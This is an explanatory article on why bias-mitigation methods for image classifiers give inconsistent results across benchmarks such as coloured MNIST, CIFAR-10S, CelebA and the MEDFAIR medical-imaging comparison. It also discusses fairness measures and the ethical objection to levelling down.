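# Why bias-mitigation methods for image classifiers can succeed on one benchmark and fail on another

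## Image classifiers, subgroups and the main bias-mitigation methods

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as blond and not blond, or pneumonia and no pneumonia. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and many make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. Researchers measure this by dividing people into subgroups according to a sensitive attribute, such as sex, age or skin tone, and comparing the classifier's performance across them. Bias mitigation means changing the data, the network or the training procedure to try to make a classifier work equally well for all subgroups.

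These methods have produced inconsistent results. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) introduced a way to remove unwanted information from a network's internal features, and it beat training without mitigation on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the label. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, tried methods of the same family on small photographs of objects, some in colour and some in greyscale, and got worse classifiers than they did without mitigation. Broader comparisons have since found the same inconsistency. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) write in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that "no method consistently succeeds".

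### Ordinary training and its shortcuts

A network for classifying images has two parts. The many-layered feature extractor turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer, called the head, computes a weighted sum of the features as the score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Training needs n images x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Ordinary training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss:

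minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's prediction for image i. The software computes the loss on a small batch of images, uses the gradient to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, takes a small step that way and repeats, often for dozens of passes through the data. The formula does not include the sensitive attribute. Every image counts once, so a group's weight in the average is its share of the data.

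An image classifier trained to minimize average loss can learn any pattern that lowers it, including spurious correlations. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use this term for patterns that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to what the label means. In one of their examples, most training photographs of a tench, a kind of fish, show an angler holding it, so the classifier treats an angler as evidence of tench. In a more alarming example, a pneumonia classifier relied on the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

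Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define spurious correlation formally in *Change is Hard*. They use "core" for the features that define the class. An attribute a is spuriously correlated with label y if P(a | y, core) is much larger than P(a | core) in the training data, while the two are equal in the test data. They distinguish this from attribute imbalance, where one group is rarer, and class imbalance, where one label is rarer. Neither requires a link between group and label. Training sets can also be biased because a condition looks different in different groups or because people label it differently across groups.

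CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is the standard example involving people. The task is to recognise blond hair. In the 162,770 training images, 24.2% of the women are blond but only 2.0% of the men, 1,387 in all. A classifier that was perfect on women and answered "not blond" for every man would be right about 99.1% of these images and wrong about every blond man. Those errors would add little to the average loss.

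Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) observed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, including those from rare groups, but fail on new images from those groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) illustrate the mechanism with an artificial example in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Their data has one strong spurious feature, one weaker core feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. Ordinary training produces a model that uses the spurious feature to classify the majority and memorises the minority examples by their noise. That noise does not recur in new examples, so memorising it does not help the model classify them.

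### Hiding the attribute from the features

Fair representation learning aims to learn features that do not reveal the sensitive attribute. The reasoning is that if the features contain no information about sex, the last layer cannot use it as a shortcut. The most common form is adversarial debiasing, which adapts a method from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). The method was designed to help networks trained on one source of data work on another, and fairness researchers replaced the data source with the sensitive attribute.

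The set-up adds a second head, the adversary, which predicts the attribute from the same features that the label head uses. With g for the extractor, h for the label head, h′ for the adversary, Y for the label, A for the attribute and CE for the logarithmic loss above, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, write the objective as

minimise over g and h, maximise over h′: CE(h(g(X)), Y) − λ · CE(h′(g(X)), A)

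In each training step, an image passes through the extractor and both heads make a prediction. Training then adjusts the label head and the adversary to lower their own losses, and adjusts the extractor to lower the label head's loss and raise the adversary's. The number λ sets how much label accuracy the procedure will give up to hide information from the adversary.

Ganin and colleagues train the extractor against the adversary with ordinary software by inserting a gradient reversal layer between them. The layer, which has no parameters, leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so the extractor learns features that make the adversary's predictions worse. The goal of training is a saddle point, where neither side can improve while the other stays fixed. *Learning Not to Learn* states the same aim as a penalty on mutual information,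 which is zero when the features reveal nothing about the bias.

There are two theoretical objections to removing an attribute from a classifier's features. Wang and colleagues raise the problem of redundant encoding. A bank that hides an applicant's sex but sees the occupation "nurse" can still guess the sex, and to prevent this it would have to discard employment history, which it needs. Zhao and colleagues restate a theorem from 2019: if the features are independent of the attribute, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in how common the label is between them. In CelebA, the difference in how common blond hair is between the sexes is 22.2 percentage points, so at least one sex would have an error rate of 11.1% or more. This minimum depends on the data the classifier is applied to, and it drops to zero on test data where blond hair is equally common in both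 sexes.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is the class-conditional version, which uses one adversary for each label. One predicts sex among blond people, the other among people who are not blond, and the extractor is trained against both. The features can then differ between men and women overall, to the extent that hair colour differs, but not among people with the same hair colour. They also replace the average error with the balanced error rate (the false-positive rate plus the false-negative rate), so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. If the features align perfectly within each label, any classifier that uses them has the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate in both groups, and the theorem's minimum no longer applies.

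### Changing how much each group counts

Rebalancing changes the mix of training images without changing the network. Subsampling discards images until every chosen group is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting keeps every image but draws those from rare groups more often, or multiplies their loss, which has the same effect on average. If there are k groups and L(g) is the average loss in group g, the training objective becomes (1/k) Σ L(g) instead of the average loss over all images.

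Idrissi and colleagues list the CelebA counts for the four combinations of sex and hair colour, and the rest follows by division.

| Cell | Training images | Left after subsampling | Average draws per image in one reweighted pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 1,387 | 1.8 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 29.3 |
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 1,387 | 0.57 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 1,387 | 0.61 |

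Both methods make half of the men and half of the women in the training mix blond, so sex no longer predicts hair colour. Subsampling discards 97% of the data, leaving 5,548 images. Reweighting shows the network each image of a blond man about 29 times per pass, and Wang and colleagues warn that exact copies encourage memorisation. In Idrissi and colleagues' artificial example, reweighting worked only if they stopped training at the right moment.

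The choice of cells to balance matters at least as much as the choice between the two techniques. Balancing by sex alone, with equal numbers of men and women, still leaves 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men blond, so the shortcut works as well as before. Balancing by hair colour alone, with 24,267 images of each hair colour, helps a little, but about 65% of the women and 11% of the men would be blond. Only balancing all four cells removes the correlation.

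Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the fixed weights by weights that follow the losses. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss of whichever group is currently worst off:

minimise over θ: the largest L(g) among all groups g

Training only on whichever group is currently worst is unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift weight between groups gradually. Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The program draws an image, multiplies its group's weight by an exponential function of the loss (a higher loss gives a bigger increase), rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and updates the network by a step proportional to that group's weight. A group on which the network keeps making errors therefore counts for more in training, whatever its size. Rebalancing by group counts doesn't respond to errors, even though a small group may be easy to classify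 and a large one hard. Sagawa and colleagues also show that, for neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that lead to the group DRO solution.

Group DRO and reweighting share a weakness. If a network fits every training image perfectly, the loss is zero in every group, so it makes no difference which group is weighted most. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. Because small groups are easier to memorise, they also tried adding C/√n(g) to each group's loss, where n(g) is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This term is about seven times as large for blond men in CelebA as for the largest group. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns of another problem. If one group has many wrong labels, its loss stays high unless the network memorises the errors, so the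 network may never reach equal losses. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where labels are often doubtful.

### Separate heads, a new last layer, altered images

Another approach gives each subgroup its own head on top of a shared feature extractor. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Mitigator*, write the objective as the ordinary average loss, except that the prediction for each image comes from the head of that image's group. Training on a photograph of a man updates the men's head and the extractor, but not the women's head. Because the men's head is trained only on men, being a man carries no information about the label there. However, each head still learns its own group's base rate, and blond hair appears in 2% of the images used to train the men's head.

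If the person's attribute is known at test time, one can use the head that matches it. Wang and colleagues also add up each class's scores across all heads and choose the class with the highest total, which doesn't require knowing the attribute. Alloula and colleagues use the prediction from the head with the strongest output.

Last-layer retraining is based on a more optimistic view, that ordinary training already produces useful features. In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues train a network normally, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from every group. Because only the last layer changes, this step is logistic regression and takes minutes. They repeat it ten times on different balanced samples, using a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and average the resulting weights.

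Last-layer retraining can work only if the feature extractor has learned the core features despite the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Networks that relied heavily on the background still recognised the birds well when the background was plain grey. The condition did not hold in an extreme case, where a very simple shortcut always matched the label and the core feature was much harder to learn. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group, but that the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

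Data augmentation does not use group information. Each time a training image is used, the software alters it at random and keeps its label, which makes the image harder for the network to memorise. Wang and colleagues pad each image by four pixels, cut out a random square of the original size and sometimes mirror it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) includes two stronger methods: RandAugment, which applies a random series of distortions, and Mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. Training still minimises the average loss, now over the altered images.

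Augmentation requires no group labels for training. Adversarial debiasing, group DRO and separate heads require them for the whole training set, while last-layer retraining requires them only for the small balanced set it uses. But every method has settings to choose, and Idrissi and colleagues stress that researchers usually choose them using validation images with group labels, even for methods presented as not needing such labels.

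### Measures of fairness and two kinds of test

The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, so it depends on whether a "group" is all men or only blond men. Medical studies often use the AUC instead, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks cases, so two groups can have the same AUC and still have different error rates once a clinic sets one threshold for everybody.

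Two further measures compare the classifier's answers across groups. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give each answer equally often in every group, regardless of the true labels. Equalised odds requires this only among people with the same true label, so that true-positive and false-positive rates match across groups. With CelebA's proportions, the measures can diverge widely, both for a perfect classifier and for the hypothetical one that never calls a man blond.

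| Measure | Perfect classifier | Never calls a man blond |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap, women against men | 0 points | 2.0 points |
| Worst-group accuracy, four cells | 100% | 0% |
| AUC among men | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gap in demographic parity | 22.2 points | 24.2 points |
| Gap in true-positive rate (equalised odds) | 0 points | 100 points |

The two look almost equally unfair by demographic parity but almost equally fair by the accuracy gap. A gap can also close because the model gets worse on the better-off group (levelling down), so a gap means little without each group's accuracy.

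The last distinction is between same-distribution and unbiased tests. A same-distribution test draws its images from the same source as the training images, usually by splitting one collection at random, so it keeps any spurious correlation. An unbiased test uses images without the training bias. *Learning Not to Learn* targets this setting, where bias and label share a great deal of information in the training data and almost none in the test data. The Waterbirds test set is also unbiased, with each type of bird spread equally over land and water backgrounds. However, when Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data, so the average estimates accuracy on the biased distribution.

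The appropriate test depends on whether the correlation will still hold where people use the classifier, and the choice of test can reverse a ranking. The classifier that never labels a man blond scores 99.1% on a same-distribution test but 75% on an unbiased test with four equal cells. A classifier that does not use sex as a cue and is right 90% of the time in every cell scores 90% on both tests, so it ranks lower on the first and higher on the second.

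## Adversarial debiasing on coloured digits, greyscale objects and celebrity faces

Adversarial debiasing helped on the coloured digits but hurt on the small pictures of objects. A third study, published in 2022, found that on celebrity faces it lowered accuracy for both sexes, including the one on which the classifier was already less accurate. The studies used several versions of the method, but all three included one that Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker published in 2018. This version adds a term called a confusion loss to the objective, which trains the feature extractor to make the adversary give every value of the attribute the same probability.

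### A colour for every digit

*Learning Not to Learn* builds its main benchmark from MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits. The researchers gave each of the ten digits its own colour, then coloured every training image with a shade drawn from a normal distribution centred on its digit's colour, so zeros came out reddish and ones close to teal. They coloured each test image with one of the ten colours at random, which made colour useless for telling digits apart. A smaller variance in the training shades strengthens the bias because colour then predicts the digit more reliably. The researchers tried seven variances from 0.02 to 0.05.

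The researchers generated the adversary's colour labels automatically by downsampling every image and rounding its colours to eight levels. They trained the feature extractor against the adversary using both gradient reversal, which pushes the adversary towards wrong guesses, and an entropy term, which pushes it towards uncertain ones. Uncertainty matters because an adversary can be reliably wrong only if the features still contain the colour.

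The debiased network beat both ordinary training and the confusion loss at all seven levels of bias. It also did about as well as a network that saw only greyscale versions of the images, and slightly better in most runs. This is a demanding comparison because MNIST was originally greyscale, so removing the colour loses almost no useful information. The researchers also recoloured all the test digits with the colour of a single class. The ordinary network's answers then clustered on particular digits whatever the image showed, while the debiased network's answers did not.

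Other groups also used the benchmark. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) used it to show that a heavier penalty removes more colour information, and recommended the heaviest penalty that still lets the network fit its training data. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) kept the same construction and range of variances.

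Photographs gave more mixed results, even in the original study. The researchers trained one network on 10,047 pictures of bright dogs and dark cats. On dark dogs and bright cats, ordinary training reached 75.0% accuracy and their method reached 90.3%. They also trained on faces of women under 30 and men of 40 or over, and tried to predict sex without using age. On younger men and older women, accuracy rose only from 59.9% to 68.0%, where guessing would give 50%. When they predicted age without using sex, accuracy on a mixed test set went from 77.2% to 77.4%, and the confusion loss lowered it to 75.1%.

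Their explanation is that colour has nothing to do with which digit an image shows, so a network loses nothing by ignoring it. Age and sex are not independent of each other, so removing information about one can remove information about the other. They concluded that removing a bias requires understanding it first.

### Objects in colour and in greyscale

Wang and colleagues modified CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels square. In their version, CIFAR-10S, 95% of the training pictures are greyscale in five classes and 5% in the other five, so colour and greyscale are equally common overall. The test set includes every standard test picture once in colour and once in greyscale, so colour is unrelated to class.

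Ordinary training on this mixture reached 89.0% accuracy on the colour copy, compared with 93.0% for a network trained only on greyscale images and 95.1% for one trained only on colour images. The mixture contains strictly more information than the all-greyscale set, but it produced a worse classifier because the network tended to assign any colour image to one of the five mostly coloured classes.

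| Training method | Colour copy | Greyscale copy | Mean accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling the rare pictures | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 0.101 |
| Adversarial, reversed loss | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 0.094 |
| Separate heads, matching head only | 89.2% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 0.069 |
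| Separate heads, scores added up | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.004 |

The bias score measures how much the network's answers depend on colour. For each class, Wang and colleagues count the colour and greyscale pictures that the network assigned to it, calculate the larger group's share of the total, and subtract 0.5. The score is the average over all classes, and it is 0 if the network assigns as many colour as greyscale pictures to every class.

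Both adversarial methods lowered accuracy by more than four points and made the bias score worse. Careless training is an unlikely cause, because Wang and colleagues tuned the settings on 10,000 held-out images and got similar results with other combinations of layers and losses.

They blame redundant encoding, the problem they illustrate with the bank and the nurse. A network that is good at recognising objects also picks up differences between colour and greyscale pictures, even if nothing in training rewards this. To test this, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the features of a network trained only on colour pictures, which had no skew to exploit. The classifier could tell colour from greyscale with 82% accuracy. Training the extractor to suppress such differences therefore damages features it needs for the main task. In a plot of the debiased features, the object classes overlapped,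 as did the colour and greyscale pictures.

The same kind of linear classifier recognised colour 99.0% of the time before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards. Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the training worked, though 78.2% is still well above chance (50%) and close to the figure for the network that never saw any skew. The training also lowered the network's accuracy by several points. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) suggest a further cause: turning a picture grey changes how the object itself looks.

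Separate heads did best by a clear margin, but only when Wang and colleagues added up the scores of both heads. Using just the head that matches the picture gained almost nothing, because each head was trained on only 250 pictures per class for five of the ten classes. The combined heads still led when Wang and colleagues replaced the greyscale pictures with pictures of similar objects from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They reached 83.5%, compared with 79.4% for ordinary training and 74.1% for the better adversarial method.

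Separate heads need plenty of data. When *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) trained them on a small subset of CIFAR-10S, their accuracy on colour images fell to 59.25%. Any method would lose accuracy with so few examples, but their bias score also rose, from 0.004 to 0.027.

The ranking changed again on CelebA. Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognise 39 attributes, such as smiling, and scored 34 of them by mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it. They weighted the test photographs so that men and women counted equally among the people with each attribute. Ordinary training scored 74.7%, the confusion loss 71.9%, separate heads 76.3% and oversampling 77.6%. On the ImageNet version of the object task, oversampling did worse than ordinary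 training because the network memorised the few rare pictures. Wang and colleagues think oversampling works best when the groups look alike, the skew is modest and the dataset is large.

### Smaller gaps and worse classifiers on CelebA

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a wider range of methods on CelebA. They left the link between sex and each attribute in place and measured results separately for each sex. The figures below are averages over 13 attributes, including smiling, glasses and blond hair. The true-positive rate is the share of people with an attribute whom the classifier correctly identifies. Because the researchers used different code for different methods, each method should be compared with the ordinary training listed above it.

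| Training method | Accuracy, better-off sex | Accuracy, worse-off sex | True-positive rate, better-off sex | True-positive rate, worse-off sex | Gap in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary, one network for all attributes** | 93.66 | 89.52 | 72.29 | 57.09 | 15.20 |
| Reweighting | 93.35 | 89.06 | 67.41 | 59.74 | 7.67 |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 93.15 | 88.08 | 59.59 | 40.72 | 18.87 |
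| Separate heads | 93.04 | 88.93 | 75.61 | 66.05 | 9.56 |
| **Ordinary, one network per attribute** | 94.46 | 90.14 | 73.88 | 61.34 | 12.54 |
| Fairness penalty | 94.42 | 87.86 | 56.11 | 52.34 | 3.77 |
| Synthetic faces, adaptive (g-SMOTE) | 94.44 | 90.36 | 74.06 | 59.78 | 14.28 |

Every existing method that Zietlow and colleagues tried lowered accuracy for the worse-off sex. The fairness penalty, which adds to the loss the squared difference between the average scores of men and women who have the attribute, is the clearest case of levelling down. It cut the gap in true-positive rate from 12.54 points to 3.77 by lowering the rate for both sexes, by about 18 points for the better-off sex and 9 for the worse-off. Accuracy hardly changed for the better-off sex but fell by more than two points for the worse-off, so the accuracy gap grew.

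The confusion loss failed on every measure in the table. Both accuracies and both true-positive rates fell, and the gap between the rates widened.

Separate heads are harder to judge. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points for each sex, but the classifier found more of the men and more of the women who had the attribute. A classifier can do that by predicting the attribute more often, which is why Zietlow and colleagues prefer worst-group accuracy as a measure. Separate heads could still be the better choice in a task where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. Several of the accuracy differences are also under one point. All the figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each method at the stage in training when its worst-group accuracy on the evaluation images was highest.

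Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to how closely large networks fit their training data. They split the expected error in a group G into three parts. N(G) is noise in the labels, B(G) is the systematic error of a model too simple for the data, and V(G) is the variance, the extra error that arises when the model generalises from its training set to new images. The gap between groups A and B is then

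gap = |N(A) + B(A) + V(A) − N(B) − B(B) − V(B)|

For small models, noise and systematic error dominate. Both show up in the training data, so a fairness constraint applied there can balance them. Image datasets usually keep a single label per picture, which makes the measured noise zero, and a large network reduces the systematic error to almost nothing. That leaves

gap ≈ |V(A) − V(B)|

This part of the gap does not appear during training, because once the network fits every training image, there are no training errors left for a fairness constraint or group DRO to correct. The gap on new images can still shrink if the classifier gets worse. At the extreme, a classifier that guesses at random has the same true-positive rate in every group.

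If variance is the cause, more varied training data for the worse-off group should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated such data with a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic faces. Their method, g-SMOTE, takes the lists for a few similar faces with the same label, averages them using random weights and renders the result as a new face. The adaptive version adds faces from whichever group the classifier performs worst on in held-out images.

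With two groups, this raised accuracy for the worse-off sex by only 0.2 points, and the gap in true-positive rate grew. With four groups, divided by sex and attribute, the effect was larger and there was a real trade-off. Averaged over 32 attributes, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

### Three aims that one score cannot cover

The studies disagree partly because they did not test for the same thing. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, sort research on fairness by three aims:

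- **Group parity:** some rate, such as the share of positive answers or the true-positive rate, should be equal across groups. Absolute performance is secondary.
- **Same-distribution accuracy:** the classifier should be as accurate as possible for each group on a same-distribution test.
- **Unbiased accuracy:** the classifier should be as accurate as possible for each group on an unbiased test.

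An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that three classifiers have the following accuracies for groups A and B.

| Classifier | Same-distribution test, A | Same-distribution test, B | Unbiased test, A | Unbiased test, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 85% | 80% | 65% |
| Method P | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Method Q | 90% | 82% | 88% | 80% |

On each test, Method P is equally accurate for both groups, so it has the best group parity. On the same-distribution test, however, ordinary training is more accurate than either P or Method Q for both groups. On the unbiased test, Q is the most accurate of the three for both groups. A comparison based only on the gap between groups would therefore favour P, and one based only on same-distribution accuracy would favour using no mitigation.

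Fair representation learning began as a way to achieve group parity, and Jones and colleagues argue that researchers have since applied it to other aims without checking that it suits them. The CelebA study by Zietlow and colleagues is an example, because it judged the methods by their accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data. We should expect adversarial debiasing to do poorly on such a test, since Jones and colleagues prove that removing useful group information cannot improve accuracy there.

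But the difference in aims cannot explain everything. The coloured digits, CIFAR-10S, and Wang and colleagues' version of CelebA all use unbiased tests. The difference in method cannot be the whole explanation either, because the confusion loss appears in all of these studies. It raised accuracy from 92.5% to 95.2% on a mixed test set of dogs and cats, but lowered it from 88.5% to 83.8% on CIFAR-10S. Something about the data must matter as well, such as how closely the unwanted information is tied to the information the classifier needs.

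### The moral objection to levelling down

The choice between these aims is also ethical. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. Its recall (true-positive rate) is lower for Black patients than for white patients, so it more often classifies Black patients who will develop cancer as low-risk.

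The developers can first relabel some Black patients from low risk to high risk, starting with the cases where the system is least confident. This finds more future cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point, further relabelling would cause too many false alarms. If a gap in recall still remains, the developers could close it by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk, but more white patients' cancers would go unnoticed and no Black patient would be better off.

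Many methods equalise recall partly by lowering it for the better-off group, even though nobody intended this. Recall can be equal at any level, and developers usually want to keep as much overall accuracy as they can. They lose the least accuracy by changing the least confident predictions in both groups, which raises recall in the worse-off group and lowers it in the other. Raising recall only in the worse-off group would mean overriding more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy further.

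The objection can be set out in steps:

1. What makes an outcome better or worse is how it affects people. Philosophers call this the person-affecting view.
2. An accurate prediction is good for a patient, and a missed cancer is bad.
3. Levelling down makes predictions worse for some patients and better for none.
4. It therefore harms some patients and directly benefits nobody.
5. Harming people needs a justification, and a smaller gap alone does not provide one.

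Developers should therefore not level down unless they can point to some indirect benefit that outweighs the harm.

A strict egalitarian rejects the first step, holding that equality is good in itself and that inequality is bad even when it has no bad effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a government that equalises access to public housing by abolishing it. A strict egalitarian would say that this improves the situation in at least one respect, although tenants lose their homes. The position is consistent, but it has severe consequences if equality is the only thing that counts. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen imagine a lifeboat with three passengers that will sink unless one goes overboard, a case in which strict equality would favour letting all three drown.

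Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by being pluralists, who value both equality and welfare. A pluralist can say that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. Christiano and Braynen build welfare into the principle of equality, so that an equal outcome is better when everyone is better off. The objection therefore does not refute egalitarianism in general, but a pluralist must still say how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. For the fairness penalty on CelebA, that means deciding whether narrowing the gap by about 9 points justifies missing 18 more out of every 100 people with the attribute in one sex and 9 more in the other. Egalitarians cannot defend the confusion loss on these figures, since it made both sexes worse off and widened the gap.

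Equality can also be valuable for its effects, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this sometimes justifies levelling down. Levelling down can remove an unfair advantage in a competition for scarce resources. Few American colleges could afford to fund every sport as lavishly as they have funded prestigious men's teams, so equal treatment may require cutting the men's budgets. Levelling down can also apply political pressure. When opponents of same-sex marriage sued to block it, Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences until the courts ruled, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A developer could similarly hold back a model that works well only for the majority until it works for everyone.

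Neither defence applies easily to medical diagnosis. One group does not have to give up accuracy for another to have it, and software that misses more cancers without anyone noticing puts no pressure on anyone. Levelling down can also harm the group it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the city had shown contempt for the Black residents who had asked to share the pools.

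Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. Developers would, for example, choose the lowest acceptable recall and adjust the decision threshold for each group that falls below it. Lowering recall for the better-off group would not help meet that minimum. On Adult, a dataset of personal records, this method closed the gap in positive decisions between men and women without reducing the rate for men. The evidence is limited because the results are from the training data and the dataset contains no images. The method also usually loses more overall accuracy than an equality constraint for the same reduction in the gap. In screening, some of the lost accuracy would come from extra false alarms in the group that the change is meant to help.

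*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the objection into the training procedure by requiring that no group does worse than under ordinary training. The method trains a specialised classifier for each group, but uses it only if it is at least as accurate for that group as the ordinary classifier on validation images. A solution always exists, because every group can keep the ordinary classifier. The paper reports smaller gaps without harm to any group on three medical datasets and two collections of faces. The guarantee covers only the validation images, so it carries over to new patients only if they resemble the patients in those images.

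## Two broad comparisons: MEDFAIR (2023) and NH-Fair (2026)

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each research group chooses its own datasets, networks, settings and measures of success. Two benchmarks avoid much of this problem by running many methods under the same conditions. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022; conference version 2023) tested ordinary training and ten other methods on medical images. NH-Fair (Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen methods on faces, skin lesions and birds, and also tested large vision-language models. No bias-mitigation method reliably beat ordinary training in either benchmark, and several helped on one dataset but hurt on another.

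### Medical images and the choice of a final model

Zong and colleagues drew on most of the families of methods then in use. Three were adversarial: LAFTR, the class-conditional version by Zhao and colleagues, and the method from *Learning Not to Learn*. Two others, EnD and ODR, are designed to keep information about the sensitive attribute in a separate part of the features. The study also included resampling, separate heads and group DRO. The last two methods, SAM and SWAD, use no group information. They search for parameters that can change a little without raising the loss much, and SWAD does so by averaging parameters from many training steps.

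MEDFAIR's ten datasets range from little more than a hundred brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays, and also include images of skin lesions, eyes, lungs and hearts. The sensitive attributes are age, sex, race and skin tone. Every method used the same kind of network and got 20 tuning runs for each combination of dataset and attribute. In all, MEDFAIR trained more than 7,000 models.

Tuning produces many candidate models, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. Zong and colleagues compared three rules, all applied to validation images:

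- **Overall performance:** choose the model with the best result over all patients together.
- **Worst group:** discard any model that another one matches or beats in every group and beats in at least one, then choose the model with the best result in its worst group. The technical name is minimax Pareto selection.
- **Distance to the optimum:** take the best result that any candidate achieved in each group, imagine a model that combines them, and choose the candidate closest to it.

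The rules can disagree completely. Suppose that group A makes up 80% of patients, and that tuning has produced three models with these invented accuracies:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Overall | Worst group | Distance to (92, 86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 80% | **89.6%** | 80% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 89% | 84% | 88.0% | 84% | **3.6** |
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 85.2% | **85%** | 7.0 |

Each rule selects a different model, although the training method is the same.

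### What the rank test can detect

To compare methods across datasets, Zong and colleagues ranked all eleven on each of 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks. If the methods were equally good, each would average about 6. The Friedman test checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, the Nemenyi test compares the methods in pairs. It counts a difference as significant only if it exceeds

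critical difference = q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of comparisons, and q is a constant that grows with k. With eleven methods and 18 comparisons, the critical difference is about 3.56 ranks.

| Method | Average rank, overall AUC | Average rank, worst-group AUC | Average rank, AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.80 | 2.79 | 6.41 |
| Ordinary training | 4.63 | 5.12 | 5.64 |
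| ODR | 4.74 | 4.79 | 5.71 |
| LAFTR | 5.25 | 4.55 | 5.58 |
| Resampling | 5.52 | 6.13 | 7.49 |
| Class-conditional adversaries | 6.22 | 6.60 | 6.38 |
| Group DRO | 6.32 | 5.69 | 5.20 |
| Separate heads | 6.72 | 7.10 | 6.48 |
| SAM | 7.67 | 7.83 | 6.35 |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 7.80 | 7.05 | 5.64 |
| EnD | 8.33 | 8.19 | 5.35 |

No method beat ordinary training significantly on any of the three measures. The method from *Learning Not to Learn*, which had beaten ordinary training at every level of bias on the coloured digits, came second to last in overall AUC.

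The methods may still differ in quality. SWAD had a higher worst-group AUC than ordinary training in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and its average advantage was about 1.9 points. This difference is not significant under the Nemenyi test, which corrects for the risk of false positives across all 55 possible pairs of methods. With so few datasets, a method has to win by a wide margin in nearly every comparison for the difference to be significant.

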